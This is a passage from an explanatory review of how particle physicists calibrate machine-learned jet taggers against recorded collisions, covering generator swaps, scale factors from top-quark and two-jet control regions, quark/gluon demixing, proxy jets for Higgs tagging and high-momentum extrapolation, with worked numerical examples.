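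CMS tested these assumptions by replacing the recorded events with Herwig events and deriving a correction from Pythia to Herwig. This test has a known answer, because physicists can simulate Herwig jets of any type and compare them directly with corrected Pythia jets. The tagging efficiencies were:

| Jet type | Prongs | Pythia | Pythia, corrected | Herwig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W boson | 2 | 0.43 | 0.33 (+0.04 −0.06) | 0.36 |
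| Top quark | 3 | 0.49 | 0.39 (+0.08 −0.10) | 0.42 |
| Hypothetical particle decaying to two W bosons | 4 | 0.53 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Heavy scalar decaying to a top pair | 6 | 0.41 | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.41 |

For W and top jets, the correction reduced the size of the difference by more than half, though it overshot by 0.03, which is within its uncertainty. For four and six prongs, the generators already agreed, so the test shows that the method does little harm there but doesn't show that it can correct a large error.

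Recorded data allow only partial checks of the correction. It improved the agreement between simulation and data for W jets in several shape quantities and in the scores of two neural-network taggers, but CMS derived it from the same jets. Top jets are a more independent test, and the two worst-described shape quantities improved there too. For W and top taggers, the scale factors from the corrected simulation agree within uncertainties with those that CMS measured directly, but generally have larger uncertainties. For four-prong jets, CMS could compare only with an earlier method that used top jets with an additional energetic gluon as a stand-in. The two methods agree, and the Lund-plane result has a substantially smaller uncertainty.

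No recorded sample exists to check the correction for jets with six prongs. For these jets, the CMS Collaboration assigns the scale factor an uncertainty of +0.18 −0.13, mostly to cover quarks that match no prong and differences in radiation between these jets and W jets. About 35% of six-prong jets contain at least one unmatched quark, compared with 5% of W jets. CMS has used the correction in a search for new particles whose jets have two to six prongs. If a corrected efficiency were still 15% too high, the search's upper limit on the production rate would be about 13% too low.

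## Measuring a classifier's efficiency in recorded collisions

Physicists can also measure a tagger's efficiency directly on real jets, a procedure called calibration. Unlike a generator swap, which compares one simulation with another, calibration compares simulation with real data. It needs only the fraction of real jets that score above the threshold, so physicists don't have to correct the inputs one by one. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* calls such corrections impractical for GN2, which reads up to 40 tracks per jet.

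### From a control region to a scale factor

A control region provides real jets of a known type, but it is rarely pure. Suppose it contains N jets, a fraction f of them of the wanted type, and N_pass of them score above the threshold. If the tagger accepts a fraction ε_other of the remaining jets, the efficiency in data is

ε_data = [N_pass − (1 − f) N ε_other] / (f N).

For example, suppose that 90% of 10,000 jets are bottom jets, that 6,350 of the jets pass, and that ε_other is 5%. The efficiency is then (6,350 − 50)/9,000 = 70%. If the simulation predicts 75%, the scale factor is 0.93. A physicist who wrongly assumed 85% bottom jets would get an efficiency of 73.8% and a scale factor of 0.98, and would miss most of the disagreement between the simulation and the data.

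The analysis then uses the scale factor to weight the simulated jets. A jet that passes gets the weight SF, and one that fails gets (1 − SF ε)/(1 − ε), where ε is the simulated efficiency. This keeps the total weighted number of jets the same. In the example, the weights are 0.93 and 1.2. An event's weight is the product of its jets' weights, so an event with two accepted bottom jets counts as 0.87 events.

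### Bottom and charm jets in top-quark events

Top-quark events make a good control region for bottom jets because nearly every top quark decays to a bottom quark and a W boson. In *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2026) calibrated GN2 on collisions recorded in 2022 and 2023. It selected events with one electron, one muon of opposite charge and exactly two jets. Most of these events come from top-quark pairs in which both W bosons decayed to leptons.

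Counting the accepted jets in events with two jets gives both the efficiency and the purity without simulation. Suppose each event contains either two bottom jets or two light jets, and the tagger never accepts a light jet. If it accepts both jets in N₂ events and one jet in N₁ events, the efficiency is 2N₂/(2N₂ + N₁). With 10,000 events, N₂ = 2,940 and N₁ = 2,520, the efficiency is 70%, and 2,940/0.7² = 6,000 events, or 60% of the sample, contain two bottom jets.

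Real samples also contain events with one bottom jet and one other jet. To account for them, ATLAS used the fact that a lepton and a bottom jet from the same top quark have a combined mass of at most about 150 GeV. It matched each lepton to a jet and defined a main region where both masses are below 175 GeV. In this region, 58% of simulated events contain two bottom jets. Three other regions, with one or both masses above 175 GeV, contain more light jets. A single fit to all four regions determined 20 efficiencies and 40 factors that correct the simulated mixture of jets. The mixture factors ranged from 0.66 to 1.30, so the simulated mixture was wrong by up to about a third in some momentum ranges.

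ATLAS measured the scale factors in six intervals of the score. The tightest interval contains the 65% of simulated bottom jets with the highest scores. The scale factors range from 0.9 to 1.3. Their uncertainty is 0.9% in the tightest interval for jets between 60 and 140 GeV, and 25% in the lowest-scoring interval for jets between 20 and 40 GeV, where few jets are bottom jets.

A second ATLAS measurement covers charm jets too. *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) uses top-quark pairs in which one W boson decays to a lepton and the other to quarks. About a third of W bosons decay to a charm quark and another quark, so a known fraction of these events contains a charm jet. ATLAS assigned the jets to the two top quarks by their momenta alone. In the tightest interval, the scale factors relative to Pythia and their total uncertainties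 are:

| Jet transverse momentum | Bottom jets | Charm jets |
|---|---|---|
| 20–40 GeV | 0.92 ± 8.5% | 1.34 ± 17% |
| 40–60 GeV | 0.94 ± 4.6% | 1.23 ± 17% |
| 60–140 GeV | 0.98 ± 1.7% | 1.07 ± 12% |
| 140–250 GeV | 0.96 ± 1.7% | 1.74 ± 32% |

The results for bottom jets agree well with those from events with two leptons. In every momentum range, GN2 accepts fewer bottom jets and more charm jets in data than in simulation, but most of the differences are within about 1.5 times their uncertainty. For light jets, a separate calibration with Z bosons gives scale factors between 1.3 and 1.5 in most intervals.

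In the generator swaps described earlier, replacing Pythia with Herwig or Sherpa changed GN2's light-jet efficiency by at most 1.3% at a working point of 70%, while the measured difference between collisions and simulation is 30–50%. Both swaps lowered the charm efficiency, by 6% and 10%, while the measured charm factors in the tightest interval are above 1. The comparison is inexact because the swaps used simulated conditions from an earlier run and slightly different thresholds. They also left the detector simulation unchanged, and badly reconstructed tracks are a common reason for accepting a light jet. Still, taking the generator difference as the whole uncertainty on GN2's light-jet efficiency would have underestimated the error by a factor of 20 or more.

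A scale factor applies only to the simulation it was calculated for. At the 70% working point, GN2's charm efficiency in Herwig is 0.904 times that in Pythia, so a charm scale factor of 1.10 for Pythia would become 1.10/0.904 = 1.22 for Herwig. ATLAS provides simulation-to-simulation factors for analyses that use another generator.

### How modelling uncertainty returns

*A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* points out that analyses that use scale factors must still estimate uncertainties, but on the scale factor instead of the tagger's output. In both top-quark calibrations, ATLAS replaced the standard simulation with alternatives, repeated the fit and took the change in the result as an uncertainty. In the events with one lepton, replacing Pythia with Herwig caused the largest changes, up to 26% for bottom jets and 13% for charm jets.

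The choice of generator affects this measurement through the background subtraction and the assignment of jets to top quarks, so its effect is small where the sample is pure. For jets between 60 and 140 GeV in the highest-scoring interval, all the alternative simulations of top-quark pairs together contribute 0.9% to the bottom-jet uncertainty. For jets between 20 and 40 GeV in the lowest-scoring interval, where light jets outnumber bottom jets, they contribute 32%. ATLAS also had to let the fit adjust the number of bottom jets mistaken for products of the W boson, and the fit raised that number to 1.56 ± 0.21 times the simulated value.

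### A quark/gluon tagger meets recorded data

Calibrating a quark/gluon tagger is harder because no common process gives a pure sample of quark jets or of gluon jets. *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* describes the most detailed attempt at this calibration. The tagger is a transformer with 2.6 million parameters that reads up to 60 constituents per jet. It was trained on 102 million Pythia jets and showed no overfitting.

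The classifier's scores peak at about 0.15 for simulated gluon jets and about 0.95 for simulated quark jets. In recorded data, the low-score peak reaches only 60% of its simulated height for jets between 800 and 1,100 GeV in the central region, at large angles to the beam. The simulation matches the data much better for jets in the forward region, close to the beam.

This plot alone is not enough to identify the error. The peak would shrink if real gluon jets looked less like simulated ones, or if the recorded sample contained fewer gluon jets than the simulation predicts. Only the first problem affects the tagger's efficiencies, so ATLAS had to separate the two classes in the data.

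It did so with two-jet events, assigning the jet closer to the beam to a forward sample and the other to a central sample. A quark that carries a large share of the proton's momentum tends to continue along the beam, so the forward sample has more quark jets. Each sample's score distribution is a mixture of the same quark and gluon distributions, as in classification without labels.

The matrix method uses the two samples' quark fractions from Pythia to solve the two mixture equations in each score bin.

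Consider an example with three score bins. The physicist observes only the forward and central rows of the table.

| | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark jets | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gluon jets | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Forward jets, 70% quark | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Central jets, 40% quark | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Forward divided by central | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.75 |

With the correct fractions, the matrix method recovers the quark row exactly. If Pythia gave a forward quark fraction of 75% instead of the correct 70%, the method would estimate that 55% of quark jets have high scores, not 60%, and the scale factor for a threshold that selects those jets would be 9% too low.

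### Subtracting one mixture from the other

Jet topics, the second method, finds the fractions from the data. It subtracts as much of the central distribution from the forward one as possible without making any bin negative. The largest possible multiple is the smallest ratio of forward to central jets in any bin,

κ = min p_F(x)/p_C(x),

where p_F and p_C are the forward and central score distributions. The quark distribution p_q is then (p_F − κ p_C)/(1 − κ). In the example, κ is 0.5, from the low-score bin. Subtracting half the central row from the forward row leaves (0, 0.20, 0.30), and dividing by 0.5 gives (0, 0.40, 0.60), the exact quark distribution. Subtracting the forward row from the central row in the same way, with a factor of 0.24/0.42 = 0.57, gives the gluon distribution.

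This works because the low-score bin contains only gluon jets, so the ratio there is the ratio of the gluon fractions, 0.3/0.6. Subtracting half the central sample therefore removes all the gluon jets. The method needs one range of scores that contains only gluon jets and another that contains only quark jets, a condition called mutual irreducibility.

Suppose instead that 10% of quark jets have low scores, so that the quark row is (0.10, 0.40, 0.50). The forward row becomes (0.22, 0.43, 0.35), the central row (0.34, 0.46, 0.20), and κ rises to 0.65. The subtraction now removes some quark jets along with the gluon jets and returns (0, 0.375, 0.625), so the quark efficiency for high scores comes out at 62.5% instead of 50%. The remedy is to put back the missing part, which is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 times the gluon distribution:

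p_q = (1 − 0.2) × (0, 0.375, 0.625) + 0.2 × (0.50, 0.50, 0) = (0.10, 0.40, 0.50).

The factor 0.2 describes how the pure classes overlap, so it cannot be measured from the data. ATLAS took such factors from simulation and needed them in most ranges of momentum and angle. If the simulation gave 0.25 instead of 0.2, the efficiency in the example would come out at 47% instead of 50%. This error would still come from the simulation, but it is much smaller than the one the correction removes.

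The method also relies on simulation to correct for differences between forward and central jets. Like classification without labels, both demixing methods assume that each class looks the same in the two samples. Forward and central jets cross different parts of the detector, so the raw scores do not meet this assumption. ATLAS therefore derived weights, mostly between 0.5 and 2.7, from simulated quark jets and applied them to all recorded central jets, both quark and gluon. Estimates of κ are also sensitive to noise, because the smallest of many fluctuating ratios tends to be too small. ATLAS merged 200 score bins into 20 to limit this effect, and used two other ways of estimating the minimum to set an uncertainty.

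### Quark and gluon scale factors

ATLAS chose a threshold in each range of momentum and angle that accepts 50% of simulated quark jets. The jet topics method gave these results for data recorded from 2015 to 2018:

| | Quark jets | Gluon jets |
|---|---|---|
| Scale factors, all ranges | 0.88–1.30 | 0.61–1.05 |
| Total uncertainty, all ranges | 10–70% | 10–95% |
| Total uncertainty, central region | 10–70% | 10–25% |
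| Total uncertainty, most forward region | 35–50% | 30–95% |

ATLAS defines the gluon scale factors in the table from the fraction of gluon jets that the tagger rejects, so a value below 1 means that the tagger accepts more gluon jets in data than in simulation. If a tagger accepts 10% of simulated gluon jets and the factor is 0.95, it rejects 85.5% of real ones and accepts 14.5%, so the gluon background is 45% larger than predicted. If the factor is 1 with an uncertainty of 10%, the smallest in the table, the accepted fraction could lie anywhere from 1% to 19%. For an analysis that relies on the tagger to remove gluon jets, the calibration therefore constrains the background much less tightly than the table suggests.

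Most of the scale factors agree with 1 within their uncertainties, but the uncertainties are so large that this is weak evidence that the simulation is right. The measurement helps to explain the missing peak. Above 800 GeV in the central region, the tagger rejects a smaller fraction of gluon jets in data than in simulation even after the separation, which suggests that Pythia describes energetic gluon jets badly. ATLAS presents this conclusion only as a possibility.

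The main sources of uncertainty vary with momentum. In the central region, the parton shower is the largest source between about 100 and 500 GeV, and the separation method is the largest above 1 TeV. At low momentum, jet energy calibration matters for both classes. For the earlier data, ATLAS estimated the shower uncertainty from the spread between Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa, all with string hadronisation. For the 2024 data, it compared two shower models within Herwig. The total uncertainties for the 2024 data exceed 100% in some ranges, partly because ATLAS had far fewer simulated events at low momentum. The choice of alternative samples also contributes to the difference from the earlier data, so part of the uncertainty depends on which simulations were available.

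Jet topics modestly reduced the uncertainty compared with the matrix method, by up to 15% for central quark jets between 300 and 1,000 GeV and up to 20% for central gluon jets between 20 and 110 GeV. Above 110 GeV, the two methods were about equally precise for central gluon jets. The two methods' scale factors agree, but this is a limited check because both use the same recorded jets and the same reweighting from simulation.

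### Stand-ins for Higgs bosons

Some signals offer no usable control region, even when the particle is known. Energetic Higgs bosons that decay to two bottom quarks are too rare and too deeply buried in other jets to measure a tagger's efficiency. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions*, therefore used proxy jets, which are common real jets that resemble the signal. It compared three kinds of proxy:

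- Gluons that split into two bottom quarks. These jets often contain additional radiation, so CMS trained a boosted decision tree to select the cleaner ones.
- Jets that contain a muon, which often comes from the decay of a bottom hadron. CMS also required two dense cores.
- Z bosons that decay to two bottom quarks. These resemble Higgs bosons most closely, but CMS had to find them as a small peak in the jet mass above a large background.

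CMS reported average uncertainties on the scale factor for the mass-decorrelated version of ParticleNet, at a working point that accepts 40% of simulated Higgs jets. Varying the decision-tree selection of the gluon jets contributed 0.048. For the muon method, varying the strictness of the two-core requirement on the jets contributed 0.275. The Z boson method has the most suitable jets but too few of them, and its statistical uncertainty alone was 0.354.

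The three methods agree within their uncertainties, although the decision-tree method generally gives higher scale factors than the muon method. CMS combined the results in a weighted average. This agreement is better evidence than the agreement between the two quark/gluon methods, because the three methods use largely different events and their main uncertainties differ.

Improving a tagger can make it harder to calibrate with proxy jets. A better Higgs tagger separates Higgs jets more cleanly from the split-gluon jets used as proxies, so the two have less similar scores. CMS has to tighten its proxy selection to compensate, and it can check only in simulation how well the proxies match the signal. The Z boson method assumes that the ratio of accepted to rejected background jets varies smoothly with mass. This assumption failed for an older CMS tagger whose score still depended on the mass.

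Searches for new particles rely on the same approach. *Search for a new heavy resonance decaying to a top quark* (2026) looks for a hypothetical scalar particle that decays to two bottom quarks. It calibrates the tagger on split gluons that a decision tree selected for their similarity to such a scalar. The scale factors range from 0.9 to 1.3 for the signal and from 0.7 to 1.2 for wrongly accepted background, depending on momentum and year. The background factors are measured on real background jets, but the accuracy of the signal factors depends on how closely the gluon jets resemble the scalar's jets. The Lund jet plane correction described earlier needs no proxy for the whole jet, but it assumes that quarks radiate alike in different jets.

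### Extrapolating to higher momentum

Control regions contain too few jets at high momentum. The two GN2 calibrations stop at 400 GeV in two-lepton events and 250 GeV in one-lepton events, but ATLAS trained GN2 on jets up to 6 TeV, and searches for heavy particles need it well above 1 TeV. *Recent Developments on the Statistical Treatment of Flavour Tagging Uncertainties in ATLAS* (Ke, Luise and colleagues, 2023) describes how ATLAS uses simulation to extend the scale factors to higher momentum.

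The scale factor at a high momentum p_T is

SF(p_T) = SF(p_ref) × R,

where p_ref lies in the highest measured range. R describes how the ratio of real to simulated efficiency changes between the two momenta. Nobody can measure R, so physicists keep the scale factor at its reference value and estimate the uncertainty on R by varying the simulation. They add its relative uncertainty to that of the measured factor. If the measured factor is 0.96 ± 2% and the variations change R by 15%, the factor at high momentum is 0.96 ± 17%.

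The extrapolation is risky because high-energy jets look different in the detector. A bottom hadron with an energy of 75 GeV travels about 6 mm on average before it decays. One with 1.5 TeV travels about 13 cm, past the innermost layers of the tracking detector, so its decay products leave fewer measured points and their tracks lie closer together. A scale factor measured with the lower-energy jets is therefore weak evidence about errors in simulating the higher-energy ones. The variations cover only the effects that physicists thought to include, such as errors in track reconstruction, so the resulting uncertainty is a modelling uncertainty of the kind that calibration was meant to replace.

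### Other mixtures and other thresholds

Analyses apply the same scale factor to every jet of a given type and momentum, assuming that the factor does not depend on the process that produced the jet. This assumption can fail when the type is a broad category, such as "light jet", which covers both quark and gluon jets. Suppose the tagger accepts equal fractions of the two in simulation, but the true scale factors are 1.2 for quark jets and 1.6 for gluon jets. A control region with 60% quark jets gives a combined factor of 1.36. In an analysis where only 20% of the light jets are quark jets, the correct factor is 1.52, so using 1.36 would make the predicted background 11% too low. Measuring the factor in a second process with a different mixture would reveal the problem.

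A scale factor applies only at the threshold or in the score interval where physicists measured it. An analysis that feeds the full score into another classifier needs a correction for every value. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) corrects the scores by shifting those of simulated jets so that their distribution matches the recorded one. The map is simple for a single score. If 30% of simulated bottom jets score below 0.80 and 30% of real ones score below 0.75, a simulated score of 0.80 becomes 0.75. GN2 and its predecessors have several outputs, so the map must also preserve the relations between them.

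Calibration is also slow. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* calls it a significant bottleneck, because each new tagger needs its own measurement and only members of a collaboration have the necessary data. As of 2024, physicists had calibrated only a few of the taggers that read a jet's constituents.

### Power that a scale factor cannot restore

Scale factors leave every jet's score unchanged, so they cannot recover lost precision. In the earlier example with 1,000 signal and 100,000 background jets, the simulated efficiencies are 50% and 1%, but the real ones are 45% and 1.2%. From the simulated efficiencies, the physicist would expect to measure 1,000 ± 77 signal jets. With correct scale factors, the result is still centred on 1,000, but its statistical uncertainty is 90, so reaching the expected precision takes 36% more data.

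The scale factors do not show whether real jets are harder to separate than simulated ones or whether the network learned features of the simulator that real jets lack. Telling these cases apart requires calibrating a second tagger on the same jets.

ATLAS has compared GN2 with DL1d, an older and simpler tagger, in both recorded and simulated collisions. At a bottom-jet efficiency of 70%, GN2's rejection in recorded data was 3.5 times DL1d's for charm jets and 1.8 times for light jets. The gains in simulation were similar, at more than 3 and 1.6 times. GN2's advantage therefore held in recorded data, at least for jets in top-quark events, where most jets have transverse momenta below 250 GeV.
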